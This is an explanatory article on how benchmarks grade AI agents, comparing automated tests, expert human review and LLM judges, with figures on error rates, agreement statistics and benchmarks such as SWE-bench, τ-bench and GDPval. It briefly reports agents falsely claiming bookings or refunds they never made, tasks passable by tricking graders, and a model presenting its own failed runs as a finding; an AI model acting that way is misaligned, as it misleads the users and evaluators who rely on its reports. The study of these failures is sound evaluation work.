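# Unit tests, human review and LLM judges as graders of AI agent tasks: how each fails and how to choose

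## What a grader does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out instructions over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. Developers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and publishing the percentage each agent completed. To calculate that percentage, they need a grader to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The grader may be a piece of code, a person or a second language model. All three make mistakes, and these mistakes affect the published score.

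### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses most of the standard terms and illustrates them with an agent that books flights.

A *task* is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, the inputs are a customer's request and the airline's initial database, and the success criterion is that the right reservation exists at the end. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. A language model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials of each task. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

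A *grader* is whatever turns a trial into a score. Suppose the transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the database holds no reservation. The outcome is a failure. A grader that queries the database will catch it, but one that reads only the final message will score the trial as a success.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 trials on τ2-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline, retail and telecom requests and compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. In 45% of the failed airline trials, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as changing a reservation with a $686 refund that was not in the database. The share was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. These claims were identified by matching phrases in the agents' closing messages, a rough method that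 agreed with hand labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

### Why agent work is hard to grade

When a model answers a question that has one right answer, grading is a comparison of two strings. An agent can reach a good result by many routes, including some that nobody foresaw. Anthropic found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order makes for brittle grading, and advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Even that can go wrong. On one τ2-bench booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, and the grader failed it. (Whether the airline would have called that a success is another matter.)

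Agents also change their environment, so a grader has to check the state they leave it in. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three criteria for this check. It should accept every state that a successful agent could reach, so if the customer asked for any morning flight, every morning flight must pass. It should also cover the parts of the environment that the agent should not change. Otherwise, an agent that books the seat but also cancels another passenger's booking will pass. Finally, the correct state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to match it.

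The length of an agent's output can also make it hard to review. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On one task, the median failed trial produced 275,373 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which would be roughly 200,000 words of English prose. A mistake near the start can affect everything after it, and a reviewer has to read a great deal to find it.

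Evaluators use three kinds of grader. A test-based grader is code that checks the outcome by running tests or inspecting files, databases or program behaviour. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, uses this kind. A human reviewer scores the work using either general expertise or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another system's work, usually with a rubric.

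### False rejection and false acceptance

A pass-or-fail grade on a piece of work can be wrong in two ways.

| | The grader passes it | The grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is correct** | Correct pass | False rejection |
| **The work is wrong or unacceptable** | False acceptance | Correct failure |

OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, had false rejections. Its checks on browser tasks looked for particular elements of live web pages, and 13 of 46 tasks broke when the sites' owners redesigned the pages. Zhu and colleagues found that this understated a leading open-source agent's performance on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. False acceptance inflated scores on KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers fed to a program but never the shape or memory layout of the data, so programs that would break under other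 layouts still passed, and the reported share of correct programs was about 31 points too high.

Papers in this field use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. For Zhu and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong solution that passes. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on which agents build financial spreadsheets, the LLM judge checks for violations, so a false positive is good work marked down. When its developers tested the judge on prepared examples, it wrongly faulted 0.31% of the clean ones and missed 3.4% of the planted errors. The rate of false acceptance was therefore about eleven times the rate of false rejection, a difference that the judge's overall accuracy of 98.2% does not show.

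A pass rate combines the agent's true success rate with the grader's two error rates, and the three can't be recovered from that one number. Suppose an agent passes 60 trials out of 100. It may be that 60 were correct and the grader made no errors, that 75 were correct and the grader rejected 15 of them, that 45 were correct and the grader also accepted 15 incorrect ones, or that 60 were correct and the grader made 15 errors of each kind.

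A score of zero is no easier to interpret. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined the 125 tasks in their record that no agent had honestly passed. On 14, the *reference solution*, the task author's own known answer, also failed. Infrastructure faults accounted for at least half of the failures on another 8, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader. For 21 more, the record did not establish that the task was solvable. The remaining 78 are plausible evidence of something agents could not do, but the evidence is thin because the record held only one run of the reference solution for 53 of them. A pass by the reference solution also does not prove that the tests would accept a different correct solution.

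Re-running a grader can catch recorded scores that the grading code does not support, but it cannot catch a fault in the code, which will produce the same wrong grade again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran a benchmark's own grading code on the saved work of five agents over 97 professional tasks. For each agent, between two and nine recorded passes came out as failures, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes.

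To estimate the two error rates, someone has to regrade a set of trials more carefully, called an *audit sample*, and sort them into the four cells of the table. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which evaluates a data-analysis agent, follows this logic. It separates each grader's verdict from whether the answer matches the truth, which people determine by inspection. The table's "correct" and "wrong" rows therefore usually depend on someone's judgement too.

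### Measuring agreement

Much of the evidence about graders takes the form of agreement: two people, or a person and an LLM judge, score the same trials and someone counts how often they match. *Percentage agreement* is that count as a share of all trials. It flatters graders whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

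κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; values below 0 are possible.

Two graders might each pass 90 of 100 trials and agree on 90 of them. If they passed trials at random at that rate, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of trials and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is so low because each grader fails only five of the ten trials that the other fails. Both pass 85 trials, both fail 5, and they split on the remaining 10. If each had passed half the trials and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

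When nearly all labels fall in one category, κ can be low even though raters almost always agree. Sediqin and colleagues had annotators rate the seriousness of 40 false claims by one agent. The annotators agreed on 36, but because nearly all the claims were rated serious, chance agreement was already 0.86 and κ was only 0.29. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but κ was 0.067 because almost every label was "correct". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each animal was fit to breed. They agreed on 53, nearly always on "yes", and κ was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but left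 the seven disagreements unchanged, κ rose to 0.77.

A low kappa beside a high percentage agreement may therefore mean only that the sample held too few failures to tell whether the graders can recognise one. It does not show that they were careless. Some researchers respond with an adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the observed agreement minus one. This gives a higher figure (0.80 for the 36 claims out of 40), but it adds no information because it is the percentage agreement on a different scale.

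Papers still commonly report percentage agreement without correcting for chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, chosen to cover the main ways of going wrong rather than at random, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban also points out that Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed graders who both score every item; rotating panels need related statistics such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. The correction can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and an agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because their percentage excludes ties.

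A deeper limitation of kappa is that it measures consistency, not correctness, so graders who share a mistake can still agree completely. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which includes simulated booking and order systems, reports that two separately written scoring programs agreed in every trial on whether the agent had reached its goal, but it warns that both could rest on the same error in the specification. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone with trustworthy labels to check a judge against should report how often the judge is right on good work and how often on bad work instead of kappa. This amounts to reporting the two error rates.

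### Task validity and outcome validity

An accurate grade can still be weak evidence of what an agent can do. Zhu and colleagues distinguish *outcome validity*, which holds when the grade reflects success on the task, from *task validity*, which holds when an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.

The airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, shows how a grader can work as its designers intended and still pass an agent that did not do the task. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, so the correct final state is an untouched database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database untouched, and the database check cannot distinguish between the two. Zhu and colleagues built an agent that returned empty responses, and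 it passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, passed 35%.

The two problems can overlap. Zhu and colleagues cite this flaw under both headings, because one can blame the task for being passable without skill or the grader for accepting a trivial state. The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to repair. A better grader fixes a problem of outcome validity, but it can't fix a task that never tested the ability in the first place. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

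### Three positions

Agent evaluations typically combine more than one kind of grader, so people mostly disagree about which to rely on when graders conflict. Some put automated tests first. Anthropic, for example, recommends code-based graders wherever they suffice, LLM judges where a task needs more flexibility, and human reviewers sparingly, as a check on the other two. Others treat expert human review as the standard and every other grader as an approximation to it, arguing that a specialist can see faults nobody thought to test for. Supporters of LLM judges argue that much agent work is too varied and open-ended for tests, and that there is too much of it for experts to review.

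They disagree on four questions. Can test writers keep their tests from rejecting correct work? Does passing the tests mean the work is acceptable to the people who would have to use it? Do human experts agree closely enough, and cost little enough, to serve as the standard? And if an LLM judge matches human verdicts on agents that people have already graded, can anyone trust it on a new agent?

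## The case for automated tests

The reasons for putting automated tests first are mostly practical. A test-based grader costs little to run, returns a verdict quickly, applies the same checks to every agent and normally gives the same verdict when rerun. If a verdict looks wrong, anyone with access to the code can find the faulty line and change it. Anthropic prefers deterministic graders, which always give the same verdict on the same input, for these reasons. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written guides help agents with specialised tasks, uses test scripts because an LLM judge's verdicts would vary.

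Low cost matters because evaluators run many trials of each task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) ran more than 40 trials of each of its 115 retail tasks while checking the tasks for ambiguity. A program can grade the resulting conversations by comparing databases, but a person would have to read more than 4,600 of them.

Automated tests make it easy to grade many trials of the same task, so they can also measure reliability. τ-bench does this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of a task. If the agent passed c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that passed 6 of 8 trials has a pass rate of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail trials, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it,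 pass^8 would have been around 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

### How SWE-bench grades a bug fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers host code and discuss changes to it. An *issue* is a bug report or feature request. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that the change works.

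SWE-bench collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests before and after each human fix. It kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

This before-and-after run also produces the two sets of tests that SWE-bench uses for grading. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass with the human fix, so they detect the bug. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times and serve as regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that already worked.

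Grading then goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's full code) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code, and its edits become a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
3. The grader takes a fresh copy of the original repository, installs the software, adds the hidden tests and applies the patch. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair it, the score is zero.
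4. The grader runs the tests. Every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test must pass, and a missing test counts as a failure.

The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. Most tests therefore check whether existing features still work, and often only one checks whether the bug is fixed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks screened by software developers, gives an example where one test is enough. A function in the algebra library SymPy crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls the function with the same text and checks that it returns the right expression, regardless of how the agent repaired the function.

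The two sets of tests also show how an attempt failed. Jimenez and colleagues name six possible results for a patch that applies:

| | All pass-to-pass tests pass | Some pass-to-pass tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **All fail-to-pass tests pass** | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| **Some fail-to-pass tests pass** | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| **No fail-to-pass tests pass** | No-op | Regression |

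Only patches graded "resolved" count towards the score. Most unsuccessful patches from 2023 models passed no fail-to-pass test, and 60–70% of those were no-ops, which left existing behaviour intact.

Tests borrowed from a human fix may depend on that fix's details. If the original programmer created a new function and the tests call it by name, an agent would have to guess the name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests showed signs of this, though later audits found that many unfair tests remained. The regression tests also cover less of the project than their number suggests. They come only from the test files that the human developer edited, so the grader can miss damage elsewhere (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

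### Tests for other kinds of work

SWE-bench relies largely on *unit tests*, which call individual pieces of a program and check the result. They need a codebase, and many agent tasks don't have one.

**End-to-end tests** check the result of a whole job. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a container (an isolated computer environment) and written instructions for a job, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a language model, version 2.1 runs hidden test scripts in the same container once the agent says it has finished, and all of them must pass. Because the scripts run where the agent worked, they can examine installed software and generated files as well as code. End-to-end tests show whether the parts work together, but a failure may not reveal which part was at fault.

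**State checks** compare records with what they should contain. In one τ-bench task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The grader computes

r = r_action × r_output

where each term is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which the only change is the bottle's return. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

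The database comparison can detect a wrong item, a wrong payment method or an unwanted change. It works because Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database could be correct, and revised them after trial runs until they were satisfied. They describe this as accepting slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast evaluation. People still have to decide what counts as success, but they do it once per task instead of once per trial.

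The second term is an example of **string matching**, the simplest kind of test. It can confirm that both amounts appeared in the conversation, but not that the agent attached each amount to the right option. An agent that wrote "about $54" would fail. For numerical answers, evaluators can allow a tolerance, as SkillsBench does.

Graders for agents that operate browsers and desktops combine several checks. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the web address and page contents. When the task was to change something, it also queries the site's underlying data, because an order confirmation page does not prove that the order exists. OSWorld's scripts inspect files, application settings, databases and the properties of on-screen elements.

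**Fuzz testing** runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. An evaluator who uses it to grade correctness usually needs a trusted program to supply the right answers. Fuzz testing can expose errors on inputs that nobody would have written by hand, but only within the range that the generator covers. KernelBench's scores were inflated because its generator covered too narrow a range.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, also compares a new program with a trusted one, but uses a fixed set of tests. The agent can run a compiled program but not read its code, and must write a replacement that behaves the same way. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version from the evaluation company Vetto, another AI agent wrote the original tests by probing each program. A test was kept only if the real program passed it and a dummy program failed it.

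### Checking the outcome or the path

τ-bench has a list of correct tool calls for every task, but uses it only to produce the correct final database. An agent can look up the order before or after it asks for the customer's preferences, or look it up twice, and still pass. A grader that required one specific sequence of calls would reject the other correct ones. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts the same method as τ-bench and notes that many different sequences are correct as long as they reach the target state.

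The drawback is that some faults don't show up in the final state. *A Matter of TASTE* lists efficiency and interaction quality among the things the method misses. Yao and colleagues concede a more serious gap: an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and the database would look the same. They accept that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

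This objection is a good reason to check parts of the path, but not to prescribe all of it. A test should check that the agent got confirmation before a refund, but not the order in which it made two database lookups. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes the grader in ToolSandbox, another benchmark of conversations with simulated users, as checking for intermediate and final milestones and for forbidden events. That scheme could forbid refunds without confirmation and leave the agent free to do everything else in its own way.

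### A security fix, requirement by requirement

Anthropic's guide outlines a grader for a task in which an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. The table shows what each automated check could establish. Anthropic's outline doesn't include regression tests of ordinary logins, so the table's row for those tests follows SWE-bench's practice.

| Requirement | Automated check | What a pass leaves open |
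|---|---|---|
| An empty password does not work | Try to log in with one | Similar inputs, such as a single space |
| A missing password does not work | Send a login request with no password value | Other ways to log in, such as a mobile app |
| The system records blocked attempts | Look for an "auth_blocked" event in the security log | Whether the record would help an investigator |
| Valid passwords still work | Run regression tests of ordinary logins | Features that no test covers |
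| The code avoids known hazards | Run static analysis, which scans code without executing it | Hazards for which the tools have no rule |
| The code is clear and fits the rest of the project | None; Anthropic's sketch uses an LLM judge with a rubric | |

An agent could pass the first two checks by adding a line that rejects exactly those two values, without fixing the underlying fault. A test writer who foresaw this could add tests for a password made of spaces or a request through the mobile app. Tests can capture most requirements of this kind once somebody has thought of them and expressed them as behaviour a program can observe. It is much harder to express clarity this way, or whether the next programmer will understand the change.

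The log check also requires the task description to specify the event's name. Otherwise, a correct repair that records "login_refused" will fail.

The sketch also includes a path check, which requires the agent to read files, edit a file and run tests. An agent that fixed the login correctly without running the tests would fail, which is in tension with Anthropic's own advice. Anthropic says the example is meant to show the full range of graders, and that evaluations of coding agents typically rely on unit tests for correctness and an LLM rubric for quality.

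### Test-graded benchmarks in 2026

AI companies still use test-graded benchmarks to present their strongest agents. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a comparison of frontier models, mainly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's launch documents. Four of its seven rows are SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement featured Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Terminal-Bench-Science, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, consists of 70 workflows from scientists' own research. The best agent at its release completed 30% of them.

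Newer benchmarks apply the method to longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) includes tasks such as reproducing an experiment and repairing a scientific analysis, and grades them with a deterministic verifier or a simulator. DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks in five languages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and the verifiers by hand, so the tests do not come from existing pull requests. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, the verifier accepts any solution with the correct observable behaviour, whatever its internal names or structure. The grader also moves the agent's patch into a clean container before running the tests, so nothing else the agent did to its workspace can affect the result.

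Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* moves further away from fixed tests. Its instructions are short and informal, like a colleague's, so its designers could not predict what a solution would look like. Instead, an AI agent follows recipes from human experts to write behavioural tests for each submission, and separate measures score the quality of the code. Tailoring the tests may reduce false rejections, but agents no longer all face exactly the same tests, which was part of the original case for using them.

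### Inspecting and repairing the tests

Evaluators can validate a test-based grader before they use it, though this catches only gross errors. SWE-bench's tests had to fail on the broken code and pass on the human fix, and SkillsBench accepts a task only if its reference solution passes every check.

Faults found later can be repaired in public. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though the benchmark had already gone through human review, LLM-assisted checks and deliberate attempts to cheat it. In one task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instruction had not mentioned. The repair added this requirement to the instruction. On five tasks, where the repairs were mainly to the tests, pass rates rose from 15% or less to more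 than 50%.

The repaired version became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, and the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that tests can be repaired. It also means developers had for months been publishing scores that were off by several points.

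The audit weakens two of the other claims. Tests are repeatable only while their environment stays the same, and 12 of the 28 faulty tasks had problems because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since release. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI has validated on its own infrastructure.

Identical tests do not guarantee a fair comparison either, because time limits can affect scores. In more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent ran out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard equivalent. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to up to 32 times the original.

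## The case for expert human review

Automated tests could check most of the requirements in the login example, but not whether the code was clear. In a legal memo, a floor plan or a market analysis, qualities like clarity are much of what the customer pays for. Those who favour expert review therefore count work as successful if a competent person in the field would accept it, and they say only such a person can judge that.

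The main argument for expert review is that professionals can recognise acceptable work better than they can specify it in advance. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they built the *Remote Labor Index* benchmark from real freelance projects. In early trials they wrote a detailed rubric for each project, and found that design work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

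A reviewer can also notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the stray black squares that GPT-5 left in more than half of the PDFs it produced for one OpenAI evaluation.

Inspecting the work can take skill. One freelance project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and photorealistic pictures of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem.

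The case for expert review also applies to code that other programmers will have to maintain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *Research Update* (2025) that people often give these systems work that no program can grade, so automatic scores may overstate how useful the systems are.

### Accepting or rejecting the work

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

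Trained workers and subject experts grade an agent's attempt as follows:

1. An evaluator reads the brief, opens the input files and studies the professional's deliverable.
2. The evaluator opens the agent's files and compares them with the professional's, taking up to 20 minutes.
3. The evaluator chooses one of three grades and writes a justification. The agent's work is either worse than the professional's and unacceptable, as good and acceptable, or better.
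4. Two more evaluators do the same independently, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Evaluators have to ask whether the work "would be accepted by a reasonable client", which is meant to keep their personal tastes out of the grade. The professional's deliverable shows them what a client paid for. However, work that is somewhat weaker than the professional's but still usable fits none of the three grades, so the evaluator has to grade it too high or too low.

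At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. A script could have caught the corrupted files, or a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Poor quality, the most common problem, most needed a person to judge it.

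The rates have since risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in 2026, gives these results for three newer models:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

The previous best was 4.2%. Some of the improvement probably comes from a better setup, since agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is too small to rank them with confidence.

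The Center for AI Safety's examples show the kind of fault that leads to a rejection. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier agents, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were rounded and unprofessional. The Center also built an LLM judge to do this work, but the judge overrated the newest models and the Center kept its human evaluators.

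### Comparing the work blind

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts choose between pieces of work without knowing who produced them. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks privately, basing them on their own work. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and a reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete it with the material provided.

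The published results cover 220 of these tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking. Graders judge each deliverable as a whole, so structure, style and relevance can count as well as correctness. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

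A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the human expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 47.6%. The graders' explanations add detail missing from the score. Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its formatting carefully, among other things.

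Work that loses in this protocol can still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to further experts, who rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. The experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's in another 23%. In the remaining cases, nearly half the sample, GPT-5's work was usable but the human's was stronger. A win doesn't guarantee good work either, since the human deliverable might be poor.

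GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month, with top scores of 47.6% and 2.5% respectively. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing and web research, while the Remote Labor Index projects are longer and include much more design and multimedia work. The two protocols also measure different things. Whichever difference matters more, a score from human experts needs as much interpretation as a score from tests.

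OpenAI has since presented GDPval as a model for other evaluations. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it said it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the public tasks and solutions in training. Privately written tasks reduce this risk, and trained reviewers do not depend on a fixed set of tests. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". But it has published the prompts and reference files for the 220 graded GDPval tasks, which weakens the protection for models trained afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, keep 230 of their 240 projects private.

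### What blinding and extra reviewers protect against

Blinding reviewers to who or what did the work keeps their opinion of its source from affecting the grade. A lawyer who knows that an AI drafted a contract may search it harder for mistakes, or may forgive mistakes that would be embarrassing if a colleague made them. Reviewers may also favour a particular AI company.

It is hard to hide completely from reviewers who produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work under review. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, so prejudice against AI work could lower the automation rate.

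Using several reviewers protects against one person's carelessness or unusual taste. Suppose each reviewer wrongly grades 10% of deliverables, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is then wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. The rate falls much less if the reviewers often make the same mistakes. For example, three people who look only at the bathroom picture and never open the 3D model will all be fooled. A vote also doesn't settle what the standard should be when experts disagree about it. Two GDPval graders of the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

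Even a low rate of false acceptance matters when nearly all the work is bad. If 2.5% of deliverables deserve to pass and reviewers also accept 2.5% of the rest, the reported pass rate almost doubles, to 4.9%. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI deliverable marked as a success when they calculated how much money agents could save. Rechecking removes false acceptances, but it cannot recover good work that the evaluators rejected.

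### Scoring the work against a rubric

Specialists can also break the professional standard down into a weighted rubric. A reviewer then marks every criterion as met or unmet:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Scoring each criterion separately makes the grade easier to explain and gives partial credit to unfinished work. But points for minor criteria can hide a serious failure. A financial report might earn 90% for its layout, sources and prose and still be useless because its main forecast is wrong.

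Epoch AI has applied this method to its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers argued for more subjective grading of real work tasks because the usual benchmarks all seemed to be hitting the same limits. Epoch AI later expanded the idea into a regular evaluation. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

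The rubrics in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) contain the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the 65% may consist mostly of the easier criteria.

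In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report contained results would have passed this work, but a researcher could see that the conclusion was wrong.

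In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on a new set of six models. None met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The choice of tasks contributes to this result, because models will tend to fail the tasks that remain once those AI can do are removed. Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

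### Human grades and automated indices

The November study also found a large difference between two models that are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the study's rubrics, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

A tie on such an index is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally useful for a particular job. One reason may be that the index averages across different kinds of task. Lee broke it down for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The choice of tasks may also matter. According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks often leave out work that is hard to grade, and models did worst on Epoch AI's more open-ended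 tasks.

Epoch AI's evaluation and the index use different tasks as well as different graders, and either difference could explain the gap. The gap therefore does not show that the index's graders made mistakes. Separating the two effects would require grading the same work both ways, as METR did with agents' attempts at 18 open-source programming issues.

The gap is also based on very little data. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, a 60-point difference on three of them would move the average by 16 points. A month earlier, the leading Claude and GPT models had tied at 65%. Fable 5.2 may be a real improvement on Fable 5.1, but with single attempts at so few tasks, luck could have a large effect on the scores.

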